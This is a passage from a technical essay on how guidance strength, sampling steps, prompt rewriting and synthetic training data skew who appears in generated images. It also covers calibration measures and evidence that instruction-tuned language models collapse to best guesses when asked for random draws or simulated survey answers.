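The last row corresponds to Stable Diffusion's default setting of 7.5, because its software counts "no guidance" as 1 instead of 0. Guidance at this setting could turn 30% into the 2% of the invented case, even with no fault in the data. The calculation is rough because it treats gender as the only difference between pictures and because real samplers only approximate the formula.

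Guidance differs slightly from a low temperature, which always favours the most common outcome. If women appeared in 20% of all pictures but 30% of surgeon pictures, guidance at w = 6.5 would raise their share of the generated surgeons to 93%. A generator could conceivably reverse a majority this way, but neither study tested whether this explains the actual results for surgeons.

Roos and colleagues found a similar effect in Biased MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds in which each digit has a usual colour. Strong guidance exaggerated the link between digit and colour for the digits with the most vivid colours. But it completely removed grey, the usual colour for nines, from the pictures of that digit. They explain that guidance pushed pictures away from grey because it is the average of all the colours.

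They therefore measured guidance on a version with only two digits, one usually red and the other usually green. When 90% of the training pictures had the usual colour, weak guidance combined with few steps produced the usual colour in less than 90% of generated pictures, while strong guidance produced it in more than 90%. The same trained model could weaken or amplify the association, depending on the guidance strength the developer chose after training.

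### Steps and added noise

The number of steps also matters. With fewer steps, the sampler makes larger jumps, accumulates more numerical error and follows the model's scores less exactly. Roos and colleagues varied the number of steps on the ten-digit pictures, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and BFFHQ, a set of faces in which 95% of the young people are women and 95% of the old people are men.

| Pictures | Association | Share in training | Share generated, from few steps to many |
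|---|---|---|---|
| Biased MNIST, ten digits | Digit has its usual colour | 90% | From below 90% to above it |
| BFFHQ | Young woman or old man | 95% | Within roughly 93% to 96% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Lawyer is a man | Not measured | 94.9% to 98.7% |

The share of women among the lawyers fell from 5.1% to 1.3%, which is only 3.8 percentage points but a drop of about three quarters. The highest step counts had fewer than 1,000 pictures each, so 1.3% would be about a dozen women at most. We can't call this amplification, because Roos and colleagues didn't establish what share of lawyers in the training data were men.

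They argue that sampling with a very large number of steps comes closest to the distribution the model has learned. If so, using few steps reduces the skew through errors that happen to favour rare pictures. It would also mean that when a sampler without guidance exceeds the training share at many steps, the model has learned too strong an association. The cause would then be imperfect learning, not task framing, although the developer's choice of sampler determines whether anyone sees the effect.

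Some samplers add a little fresh noise at each step before removing it. The more noise they added, the more often the digits had their usual colours. Roos and colleagues had expected the noise to produce more of the rare pictures, and they called the result surprising in their conference slides. The added noise had little effect at the very start, when the colour was still undecided, or near the end, when it was already fixed.

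Roos and colleagues tentatively suggest that most paths from noise to a finished picture lead to a common result, so a picture knocked off its path will probably land on one of these. This can't fully explain a rise in the common result's share. Suppose 90 of 100 unfinished pictures are heading for the usual colour, and fresh noise gives each a new 90% chance of getting it. Nine pictures would leave the usual colour and nine would join it, so the share would stay at 90%. For the share to rise, more pictures would have to switch to the usual colour than away from it, which Roos and colleagues assume but don't test. According to the slides, added noise may also correct errors from the early steps, which could explain a return to the learned share but not a rise beyond it.

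As the number of sampling steps in Stable Diffusion increased, a score that predicts how much people will like a picture soon levelled off, but the share of men kept rising. A developer could therefore use fewer steps and generate a few more women with little loss in measured quality. Even with the fewest steps, though, about 95% of the lawyers were men. Roos and colleagues acknowledge that changing the sampler's settings can't remove the bias entirely.

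### What each study holds fixed

Seshadri and colleagues kept the default sampler, with a guidance setting of 7.5 and 50 steps, and varied the baseline they compared the images with. Roos and colleagues varied the sampler. They knew the correct baseline exactly for their artificial datasets but had none for Stable Diffusion, because building one would have required the caption matching that Seshadri and colleagues devised. Neither group ran the matched comparison at several guidance strengths, which could show how much of the remaining 4.35 points comes from the sampler.

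The two studies share one prompt, "A portrait photo of a lawyer". At 50 steps, it produced 8.0% women in version 1.4, 8.8% in version 1.5 and about 2% in version 2.1. The studies used different samplers and gender-recognition models, so the new version may not be the only cause of the drop.

Prompt wording had a larger effect than the number of steps. In version 1.4, women made up 8.0% of lawyers in portraits, 26.5% with the face prompt, 39.0% when smiling and 47.7% at work. For attorneys, who do much the same job, the share ranged from 9.4% in portraits to 65.1% at work. An auditor who tried only one of these prompts could conclude that the generator favours men, is roughly balanced or favours women, depending on the prompt.

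### Prompt rewriting

Users of a commercial product may not know what prompt the generator received. In OpenAI's DALL·E 3, for example, a language model rewrites the user's request and adds detail before the generator receives it. A developer can use such a step to change who appears in the pictures. If the step adds "female" to half of all requests for a surgeon and "male" to the rest, and the generator follows these words as reliably as Stable Diffusion followed its captions, about half of the surgeons will be women, even if the generator would show only 2% women without the added words.

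Rewriting a prompt doesn't require changing the model or the sampler, but it can accidentally change the mix of people in the pictures. A rewriter that turns "an attorney" into "an attorney at work" to make the picture livelier might change the share of women more than any sampler setting would.

An audit of such a product measures the rewriter and the generator together, so the pictures of ophthalmologists from four commercial generators don't show what the underlying models learned. The developer also has to choose a baseline for the rewriter, and the right one depends on the request. Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people in February 2024 after it drew racially diverse German soldiers of the Nazi era. The company blamed tuning that was meant to show a range of people but didn't account for requests where a range made no sense.

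### Generated pictures as training data

People post generated pictures online, and developers train new models on pictures collected from the web. A skew caused by a prompt or a sampler can then become part of the next model's training data.

Suppose the generator that shows 2% women surgeons supplies half of the surgeon pictures in a new collection, and the other half are real pictures with 30% women. The new collection then has 16% women. A model that learned this collection exactly and drew from it at random would also show 16%, so a neutral sampler would no longer restore the original 30%. Sharpening at the earlier temperature of 0.22 would leave fewer than one woman per 1,000 pictures. If the first generator had drawn at random, its pictures would have contained 30% women, and so would the new collection.

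The experimental results are less clear than this arithmetic. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024), Chen, Hirota and colleagues replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the pictures in two datasets with pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then trained new models on the results. One of these models matches pictures with text and was trained on about 2.8 million pairs. As the share of generated pictures grew, this model's performance gap between age groups widened on one test, the gap between men and women narrowed, and the gap between lighter and darker skin stayed the same. About half of the results for this model showed no clear trend.

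Models that write captions gave similarly mixed results. Chen and colleagues measured how much more a model's captions revealed about a person's skin tone than human captions did, after removing explicit mentions of it. When generated pictures replaced all the real ones, this difference rose from 1.1 to 3.1 for one model and stayed at 2.2 for another.

They offer two explanations for the lack of a consistent rise. The real datasets were already skewed in similar ways, so replacing their pictures may have changed little. One validation set, for example, had 3,166 pictures of people with lighter skin and 318 of people with darker skin. Stable Diffusion also tended to blur faces in groups, which may have limited any rise by hiding gender and age from the new models, an effect that better generators would remove.

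A further reason may be that Chen and colleagues used the original captions as prompts, the condition under which Seshadri and colleagues found only 0.68 points of gender amplification. The replacement pictures therefore probably had much the same gender shares as the originals. People who post generated pictures often write shorter prompts, and some products rewrite them, so the pictures that reach the web could be considerably more skewed. The experiment also covered only one round of replacement, although Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeated rounds could worsen dataset biases.

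In *Diffusing DeBias*, Ciranni et al. generate skewed training pictures on purpose. They replace a whole training set with pictures that follow its misleading association, and train an auxiliary model on them so that it learns the association strongly. They then use that model to help a classifier avoid the same shortcut. This works because they know which pictures are generated and use them only for the auxiliary model. A developer who collects unlabelled pictures from the web can't separate generated from real ones, and may mistake an earlier sampler's output for a record of the world.

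## What calibration guarantees and what it does not

A model is calibrated when the probabilities it gives match how often the predicted events happen. Correcting a classifier for a change in prevalence works only if its scores are accurate probabilities to begin with, and a best guess is only as good as the probabilities it is based on. However, a perfectly calibrated model can still produce very skewed outputs.

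### Two definitions

The usual definition concerns only a model's top answer. Let ŷ be the answer with the highest probability, and let the confidence be that probability. A model has confidence calibration if, for every value c that the confidence takes,

P(ŷ is correct | confidence = c) = c

So if a classifier labels some photographs with a confidence of 0.70, 70% of those labels must be right.

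Distribution calibration is stricter because it covers every probability in the output. If q is the full list of probabilities that the model gives for an input, then for every such list and every label y,

P(y | the model outputs q) = q(y)

Suppose a classifier labels 100 photographs "man" and another 100 "woman", each with a confidence of 0.70. If 80 of the "man" labels and 60 of the "woman" labels are correct, its overall accuracy is 70%, so it has perfect confidence calibration. It doesn't have distribution calibration, because when it gives "man" a probability of 0.70, the photograph shows a man 80% of the time.

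Most published figures measure confidence calibration, partly because distribution calibration takes far more data to check. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) points out that distribution calibration is intractable even to estimate when there are many possible answers.

### Expected calibration error

The standard measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

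ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Take 100 invented predictions:

| Average confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.10. If we put all 100 predictions into a single bin, the average confidence is 0.81, the accuracy is 0.73 and the ECE falls to 0.08. It falls because the model's underconfidence in the lowest bin now cancels some of its overconfidence in the others. ECE figures from studies that used different bins are therefore hard to compare.

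### Proper scoring rules and refinement

A forecaster can also get a perfect ECE without knowing anything about tomorrow. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, half the days might be unsettled, with a 50% chance of rain, and the other half settled, with a 10% chance.

| Forecaster | Forecast on unsettled days | Forecast on settled days | Average gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the yearly average | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.21 |
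| Tells the days apart | 50% | 10% | 0 | 0.17 |
| Tells the days apart but exaggerates | 60% | 0% | 0.10 | 0.18 |

It rains on 30% of the days for which the first forecaster predicts a 30% chance, so these forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they are nearly useless to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The exaggerated forecasts are miscalibrated but much more informative, and they get a better Brier score.

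The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. Log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, is another. The Brier score splits into two parts:

Brier score = calibration + refinement

The calibration term is the average squared gap between the forecast and f, the frequency of rain on days with that forecast. For the exaggerating forecaster it is 0.10² = 0.01. The refinement term is the average of f(1 − f). It is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.17 for both forecasters who tell the days apart, and 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 for the one who doesn't. Lower is better for both terms.

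Recalibration can remove only the calibration term. Someone who noticed the exaggeration could read every "60%" as 50% and every "0%" as 10%, and match the best forecaster. No such rule improves a forecast that is the same every day, because it doesn't distinguish one day from another. ECE has no refinement term, so a constant, uninformative grader can score well on it. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which examines language models that grade other models' work, therefore relies mainly on the Brier score and log loss.

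### Calibration and skew

The program that guesses a surgeon's gender from the word "surgeon" answers "man" in every case, even though it is calibrated. It gives "man" a probability of 0.70 and is right 70% of the time, so its ECE is zero. It also has distribution calibration, since it gives "woman" a probability of 0.30 and 30% of the surgeons are women.

A model can also be poorly calibrated without skewing its outputs. Suppose a classifier labels pictures of 50 women and 50 men, mislabels 20 of each, and assigns a confidence of 0.95 to every label. It labels 50 people as women and 50 as men, so its outputs have no skew relative to the people in the pictures. But it is right only 60% of the time, so its ECE is 0.35.

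Distribution calibration guarantees that a model's mean probability for a label equals that label's true share, as averaging the definition over all inputs shows. Random draws from such a model therefore have no skew on average, though a best-guess rule can still add skew. Confidence calibration doesn't guarantee unskewed draws. The classifier with 200 photographs gave "woman" an average probability of 0.50, although only 80 of the photographs (40%) showed women.

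A model can also be calibrated over a whole population but miscalibrated within groups. Suppose a lender's model gives 100 applicants from each of two groups a 0.60 probability of repaying, and 75 repay in group A but only 45 in group B. Overall, 120 of the 200 repay, which matches the predicted 60%, even though the prediction was 15 percentage points too low for group A and 15 too high for group B.

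Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within each of many groups as well as overall. According to Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, a language model should be calibrated on two sets of questions at once if it can easily predict the spread of its own answers and tell which set a question comes from. They apply this to question sets that are easy to tell apart, such as maths and trivia, but groups of people may not be as easy to tell apart.

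### When the distribution changes

If the lender moves to an area where 80% of applicants belong to group B, only 51% of those with a score of 0.60 will repay, even though each group repays as before. The model is no longer calibrated because the mix of applicants has changed. Calibration depends on the distribution as well as the model, because both definitions average over the cases being scored. This is also why a score of 0.80 in the earlier disease example meant a probability of only 0.31 at the clinic.

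The best-known measurements are now mostly of historical interest. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers on pictures altered in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities. One method they compared was temperature scaling, which uses the temperature formula to correct overconfidence. Developers choose T on held-out data from the training distribution and then keep it fixed. The table gives the ECE on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, across all the altered versions.

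| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout (averages predictions while randomly switching off parts of the network) | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble (averages ten separately trained networks) | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling helped, but its error grew considerably as the alterations became stronger. When the researchers replaced some of the input categories with random ones in a set of 37 million online advertisements, it made calibration worse, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that good calibration on ordinary test data doesn't usually carry over to shifted data.

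More recent image models don't all follow this pattern. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current models tend to be underconfident on ordinary data and to have a lower ECE under shift, while older models' calibration gets worse. This may be partly because the current models start out underconfident. Suppose a model has an average confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.85, and a shift lowers these to 0.70 and 0.72. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.02 because accuracy falls more than confidence, even though the model is now less accurate. The same drops would widen the gap for an overconfident model.

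Fitting a correction on clean data does not guarantee calibration when the data change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that classify satellite images and found that under heavy cloud, temperature scaling left the ECE essentially unchanged (0.400 before, 0.403 after). The correction was fitted without cloudy images, so it couldn't account for them. Ensembles helped only partly. Methods with formal guarantees have the same limitation. Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, describes how developers can set a threshold that provably limits how often a model declines to answer, but the proof assumes that the prompts used to set the threshold come from the same distribution as future users' prompts.

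Calibration also depends on which labels count as the truth. Most datasets have one label per input, but *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) compares models with the full distribution of human annotators' labels. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators call a comment toxic, and the dataset reduces their disagreement to a single best guess by keeping only the majority label. A model that gives "toxic" a probability of 1 for every such comment is perfectly calibrated against the dataset, but its probability is 40 percentage points higher than the share of annotators who chose that label.

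### Tokens, meanings and correctness

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so there are at least three things to calibrate.

Token calibration measures how closely a model's next-token probabilities match how often those tokens come next in real text. Developers first train a language model by minimising log loss on text. Because log loss is a proper scoring rule, this training favours probabilities that accurately reflect the text, whether or not the text is true. Aboulalaâ (2026) writes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that high probability means "typical, not correct". If 80% of the passages on some subject repeat a popular mistake, a model with perfect token calibration will give the mistake a probability of 0.80.

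Meaning calibration first groups answers that mean the same thing. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France and samples 50 answers, of which 20 are "Paris", 12 are "It's Paris", 8 are "The capital of France is Paris", 6 name Rome and 4 name Berlin. The most common wording makes up only 40% of the answers, but 80% of them mean Paris, so the model's confidence in that meaning is 0.80. The model is calibrated at this level if, among all questions where its confidence is 0.80, the most common meaning is right 80% of the time.

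Correctness calibration concerns a separate estimate of the probability that a given answer is right. The model might state this estimate in words ("I'm 90% sure"), or a developer might train another program to produce it. The estimate needn't match how often the model would repeat the answer.

Recent measurements suggest that correctness estimates transfer poorly between subjects. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) moved from maths problems to factual questions and found similar overconfidence in models' stated confidence, their token probabilities and the probability they give to "true" when asked whether their answer is correct. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on maths to state their confidence before and after reasoning. This improved calibration on science and trivia questions, but noticeable errors remained.

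Recalibration partly transfers when the old and new questions are similar. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026), a correction learned on one question set and applied to another cut the ECE by 13.88 points on average. The gain was larger when the training and test questions came from the same set, and transfer was weakest to and from a set with many obscure subjects. The correction raised a standard measure of how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones by only 0.24 points, so nearly all of the improvement was in calibration rather than refinement. A change of language has a similar effect. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), which used maths problems in different languages for calibration and testing, the average error was 0.14 for token probabilities and 0.08 for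 the paper's own method.

### When meaning calibration emerges

Surprisingly, many ordinary language models are calibrated over meanings, even though nobody trains them to be. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this in three steps.

1. Suppose that whenever 70% of a model's answers share a meaning, that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Lowering its probability to 0.60 would reduce the log loss from 0.696 to 0.673, counting only whether an answer has that meaning. They prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss.
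2. They assume that training on text finds such improvements whenever they are easy to learn.
3. An adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict, before it writes the first token, how its answers will divide between meanings. It writes token by token, so it has to start shifting probability from the very first one.

Only the first step has a complete proof, but the theory makes testable predictions. To test them, the researchers ran more than 650 experiments with models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions, and sampled 50 answers to each question.

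Nearly all base models, which are trained only to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones. Models were often poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step about maths, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. Base models were underconfident on these problems. For example, the most common answer might appear in only 30 of 50 attempts, giving a confidence of 0.60, but such answers were almost always right.

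Further training often broke calibration too, usually by making models overconfident. The clearest evidence comes from three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and a version trained to imitate example answers were both trained with log loss. They were better calibrated than a third version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the responses that people or other models prefer. Since all three share the same origin, the difference probably comes from this last stage.

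The coin example suggests why. A model rewarded for each correct answer gets the most reward by always giving its most likely meaning, so a meaning that is right 70% of the time ends up with a sampled confidence of 1.00. Milder sharpening raises the confidence less. In both cases, the model's best guesses are as good as before, but we can no longer judge its uncertainty by how often it repeats them. The experiments don't show how much of the observed overconfidence comes from this.

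The theory applies only to questions that resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A correction can also fail when the test questions come from a different dataset than the training questions. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) trained models on one set of factual questions and tested them on another with the same answer format. With label smoothing, a training technique that discourages extreme probabilities, the error over meanings was as high as 1.0, where zero is perfect.

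### Calibrating for a task

The right way to group answers depends on how they will be used. *Task-Aware Calibration* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) proposes recalibrating a model over the possible answers to a particular task. A developer samples 20 responses to a prompt and maps each to the task's answer space, so that "Very harmful, so five" becomes the number 5. The shares of the answers form a distribution q. The developer then uses questions with known answers to learn a map f from each q to the corresponding distribution of correct answers. Finally, the developer applies minimum Bayes risk to the corrected probabilities, choosing the answer with the lowest expected loss under f(q).

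Suppose a model rates harmful texts and is scored by absolute error. For one text, 10% of its responses give a 3, 20% give a 4 and 70% give a 5, so its best guess is the median, 5. But among labelled texts with this response pattern, the correct rating was 3 in 30% of cases, 4 in 45% and 5 in 25%. The average error for these texts is 0.30 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 = 1.05 if the model answers 5, but only 0.30 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.55 if it answers 4.

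The difference of 0.50 is what task calibration error measures. If R(a, f(q)) is the expected loss of answer a when the truth follows f(q), then

task calibration error = average of [ R(best guess under q, f(q)) − R(best guess under f(q), f(q)) ]

Task calibration error is zero if miscalibration never changes the best answer. A program that gave "man" a probability of 0.95 for every surgeon would have an ECE of 0.25 but no task calibration error under 0-1 loss, because "man" would still be the best guess. This helps explain why, in Tomov and colleagues' experiments, task calibration error predicted well how much recalibration would help, while ECE mostly didn't.

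They tested four models. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the best guesses scored as follows:

| Task | Measure | Before | After | Task calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | Accuracy | 78.5% | 88.3% | 0.083 |
| When2Call (whether to use a tool) | Accuracy | 74.6% | 78.6% | 0.035 |
| STSB (rate how similar two sentences are) | Average error | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.589 |
| HelpSteer (rate how correct a response is) | Average error | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.117 |
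| SimpleQA (answer or abstain) | Score, higher is better | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.087 |
| TriviaQA (answer or abstain) | Score, higher is better | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.009 |

An error of 0.083 on MMLU means that miscalibration lowers accuracy by about 8.3 points. In theory, recalibration can't raise accuracy by more than this, but accuracy rose by 9.9 points, so the estimate must be rough. A second estimation method gave 0.148. Temperature scaling didn't change MMLU accuracy because it never changes which answer is most likely. The map that Tomov and colleagues used can raise the probability of one answer and lower that of another, which could correct a bias toward a particular answer letter.

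The researchers prove that no other rule using only q has a lower expected loss than the best guess under a perfect f(q). A method with access to more information, such as the model's internal states, could do better. The guarantee applies on average, not to each individual answer, and requires a limited set of possible answers. Because they learned and tested each map on different parts of the same dataset, their results don't show how well a map would work after a distribution shift.

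Recalibration also made some outputs more lopsided. On SimpleQA, the other three models abstained from every question after recalibration, which raised their scores from about −0.2 to zero. On HelpSteer, where ratings run from 0 to 4, the recalibrated model effectively stopped giving a 4. Its original ratings were too unreliable to show which responses deserved a 4, and changing its 4s to 3s lowered the average error.

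## Language models that can describe a distribution but not sample from it

All the recalibration methods above look for one best answer, so dropping a rare answer can improve the score. Other uses need a random draw, such as one simulated voter's reply. A language model with the right probabilities should be able to provide one, because the software running the model picks each token at random according to those probabilities. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) show in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* that widely used models mostly can't produce such draws.

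### The same number every time

Most of the tests used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, at a temperature of 1, with each prompt sent 200 times in separate calls. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o returned 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls. Asked for a number from 1 to 10, it returned 7 in 97% of calls, and asked to flip a coin, it returned heads in 85%.

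Stating the proportions didn't help GPT-4o sample from the distribution. Told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 calls. When the researchers swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. The percentages affected only which single answer GPT-4o gave, as they would under a best-guess rule.

The model's internal probabilities were also far from 70/30. With the 70/30 instruction, the odds of A over B were about 2.5 million to 1. Without any percentages in the prompt, they were about 665 to 1, so telling the model that B should come up 30% of the time made B far less likely. Producing a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's software allows at most 2.

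Jang and colleagues also had GPT-4o follow a standard sampling procedure, in which it wrote down a random number between 0 and 1, then answered A if the number was below 0.70 and B otherwise. The model applied the rule correctly every time, but its numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A.

### Total variation distance

To compare many such tests, they use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two distributions:

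TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Total variation distance runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no outcome in common. It equals the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. If the target is 70% A and 30% B and the model always answers A, the distance is ½ × (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.30.

The main comparison used five target distributions: a fair coin, a 70/30 choice, an even choice among five options and two uneven ones. Eight prompts asked for a single draw per call. One was the plain request, and others told the model about its bias, gave it examples or asked it to reason in steps. Across these prompts, the average distance from the targets ranged from 0.43 to 0.52. A program that always returned the most likely option would score 0.54, so the prompts barely improved on that.

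Two other prompts asked GPT-4o to describe the distribution, either as a list of 20 example draws or as a set of probabilities, from which ordinary software then drew 200 times. Both had an average error of 0.03, about what chance alone would produce in 200 perfect draws. The lists weren't really random, because their items came in almost the same order every time. GPT-4o failed again when the researchers asked for a list of only one draw.

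This contrast is less impressive than it looks because the prompts stated the target distribution. A model that answers "70% A, 30% B" after reading those figures has mostly copied them. The survey test below is harder because its prompt doesn't give the answer.

### Before and after instruction tuning

Base models are better samplers than the versions that developers have trained to follow instructions. Jang and colleagues compared three pairs on similar targets:

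| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

For all five targets, the tuned Qwen model's distance from the target was what a pure best-guess rule would give. The base models weren't reliable either, and all three did badly on both uneven five-way choices.

The developers of OLMo-2 released the model from every stage of its training, and the distance grew at each stage after the base model. It rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, to 0.411 after direct preference optimisation, and to 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Extra training alone does not explain the increase, because a version of Qwen2.5 trained further on code, without instructions, scored 0.168, slightly better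 than its base.

The base models in the table saw three worked examples in each prompt and the tuned models saw none, which weakens the comparison. In a second experiment, the researchers used the same prompt throughout and added varying proportions of the weight changes from instruction tuning to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the distance rose steadily from 0.198 with none of the changes to 0.459 with all of them, and reached 0.519 with 125%. The prompt format may therefore account for some of the 0.54 in the table, but most of the increase comes from the weights.

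### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers survey language models instead of people. They give the model a persona, which is a short description of a person with details such as age, education and political party. The model answers as that person, and the researchers pool the answers from many personas. The method assumes that each answer is a draw from the distribution of answers such people would give.

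Jang and colleagues compared two ways of estimating how a population would answer 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, each with five possible answers. The pooled answers of 100 personas had an average distance of 0.46 from those of the real respondents. When the researchers used a single prompt without personas to ask GPT-4o how the population would answer, the distance was 0.22. They also tested 100 combinations of persona and question 50 times each. In 57 of them, all 50 answers were identical.

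Suppose half the population is over 50 and supports a policy by 60% to 40%, and the other half supports it by 55% to 45%. Overall support is 57.5%. If a model has learned both figures exactly but gives each persona's most likely answer, its pooled answers will show 100% support. That is 42.5 percentage points too high, even though nothing is missing from the model's data.

The same model, with the same training data, comes twice as close to the survey when asked for percentages. This difference comes from the output requested, which is a matter of task framing. Gaps in the training data can't explain it, although researchers usually attribute the errors of simulated surveys to such gaps or to social biases that the model picked up in later training. Badly chosen personas don't explain it either. Drawing personas to match the people who had answered each question gave a distance of 0.48, no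 better than before. Even on the 25 questions where GPT-4o's stated percentages were least accurate, they were closer to the survey than the pooled answers were (0.34 against 0.49).

The remaining 0.22 means that 22% of the answers would still have to change. Some of this could be distribution mismatch. The people whose writing ends up in training data differ from the people Pew surveys, people with mild opinions may write about them less, and opinions may have shifted between the survey and the text. Imperfect learning could also contribute, as could errors in turning what the model has learned into percentages. The test can't separate these causes, so it doesn't justify attributing the whole 0.22 to the data.

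The difference between 0.46 and 0.22 is not the exact size of the framing effect, because total variation distances aren't additive. For Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, the total variation distance from the human survey answers was 0.47 for the pooled answers and 0.24 for the stated percentages. The pooled answers were 0.51 from the model's own stated percentages, so they were closer to the human answers than to those percentages.

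Some simulations need an individual answer from each persona rather than a set of percentages. For these, Jang and colleagues vary the order of the options, the wording of the question and the place of the persona in the prompt. This lowered GPT-4o's distance from 0.46 to 0.36 at no extra cost. It also brought the gaps between Democratic and Republican personas closer to the real ones, so the added variety wasn't just noise. The variety comes from changing the prompt, though, and the model still gives much the same answer to each version.

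### Three explanations of the collapse

The first explanation concerns the people who rate answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators systematically favour familiar text, a tendency known from cognitive psychology, and that models trained on their ratings learn to favour it too. A standard formula shows how this sharpens a distribution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it for training that maximises a reward R minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result is

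π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

If the ratings include a bonus for familiarity equal to α × log π₀(y), the formula raises π₀(y) to the power 1 + α/β, which has the same effect as a temperature below 1. When α equals β, the power is 2, and a model that starts with 30% women among its surgeons ends up with 15.5%, even if the answers are equally good.

The second explanation is that the reward alone is enough to cause the skew, whatever the annotators prefer. The formula also shows that small differences in reward can have large effects when the penalty is weak. At β = 0.02, scoring 0.1 higher than another answer multiplies an answer's odds relative to that other answer by about 148. If all the correct answers earn exactly the same reward, the formula leaves their proportions unchanged, but real training only approximates the formula. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement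 Learning* (2026) points out that trained models often settle on a few outcomes even when several are equally rewarded. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) describes one proposed reason, a feedback loop in which an outcome's training signal grows with its current probability. If a model gives one correct answer 48% of the time, another 32% and a wrong one 20%, the first correct answer is rewarded three times for every two times the second is, so training strengthens it more and the gap widens.

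*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reproduces this kind of collapse in very small models. After training with a weak penalty, 99.6% of their outputs were valid, but their distributions were on average 0.70 away from the target. Models of the same kind could have come within 0.36. The training involved no annotators, so collapse doesn't require annotators who prefer familiar text.

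The third explanation is that a question invites a best guess, as Wagner and Abend argue, so the model does a different task from the one the researcher intends. The wording of the prompt can't be the only cause. The prompts in the GPT-4o tests explicitly asked for random draws, and several rewordings failed. The Qwen2.5 experiment produced more collapse by changing only the weights. If the best-guess account is right, instruction tuning must have taught the models to treat even a request for a random draw as a question with one best answer.

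### What the evidence rules out

The training stages provide the most useful evidence for distinguishing these accounts. About 40% of OLMo-2's total increase came from supervised fine-tuning, before any preference ratings or rewards. Mistral's tuned model also samples much worse than its base, although its developers describe its training as supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning from human feedback. So neither annotators' preferences nor reward maximisation can fully explain the problem, unless they had already shaped the example answers. Training on those answers may have directly taught the models to give best guesses. A model that imitates answers written to be as good as possible is like one trained on the forecasters who all wrote "heads".

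*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and direct preference optimisation reduced it. This need not contradict the OLMo-2 results, since a model can give varied answers to open questions and still fail to match stated percentages. Each OLMo-2 stage also builds on the one before it, so the results can't show what each stage would have done alone. A model can also lose variety without ratings, rewards or questions in its training. The small models in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) did so when they had limited data from a synthetic language and started from a distribution that was already too concentrated.

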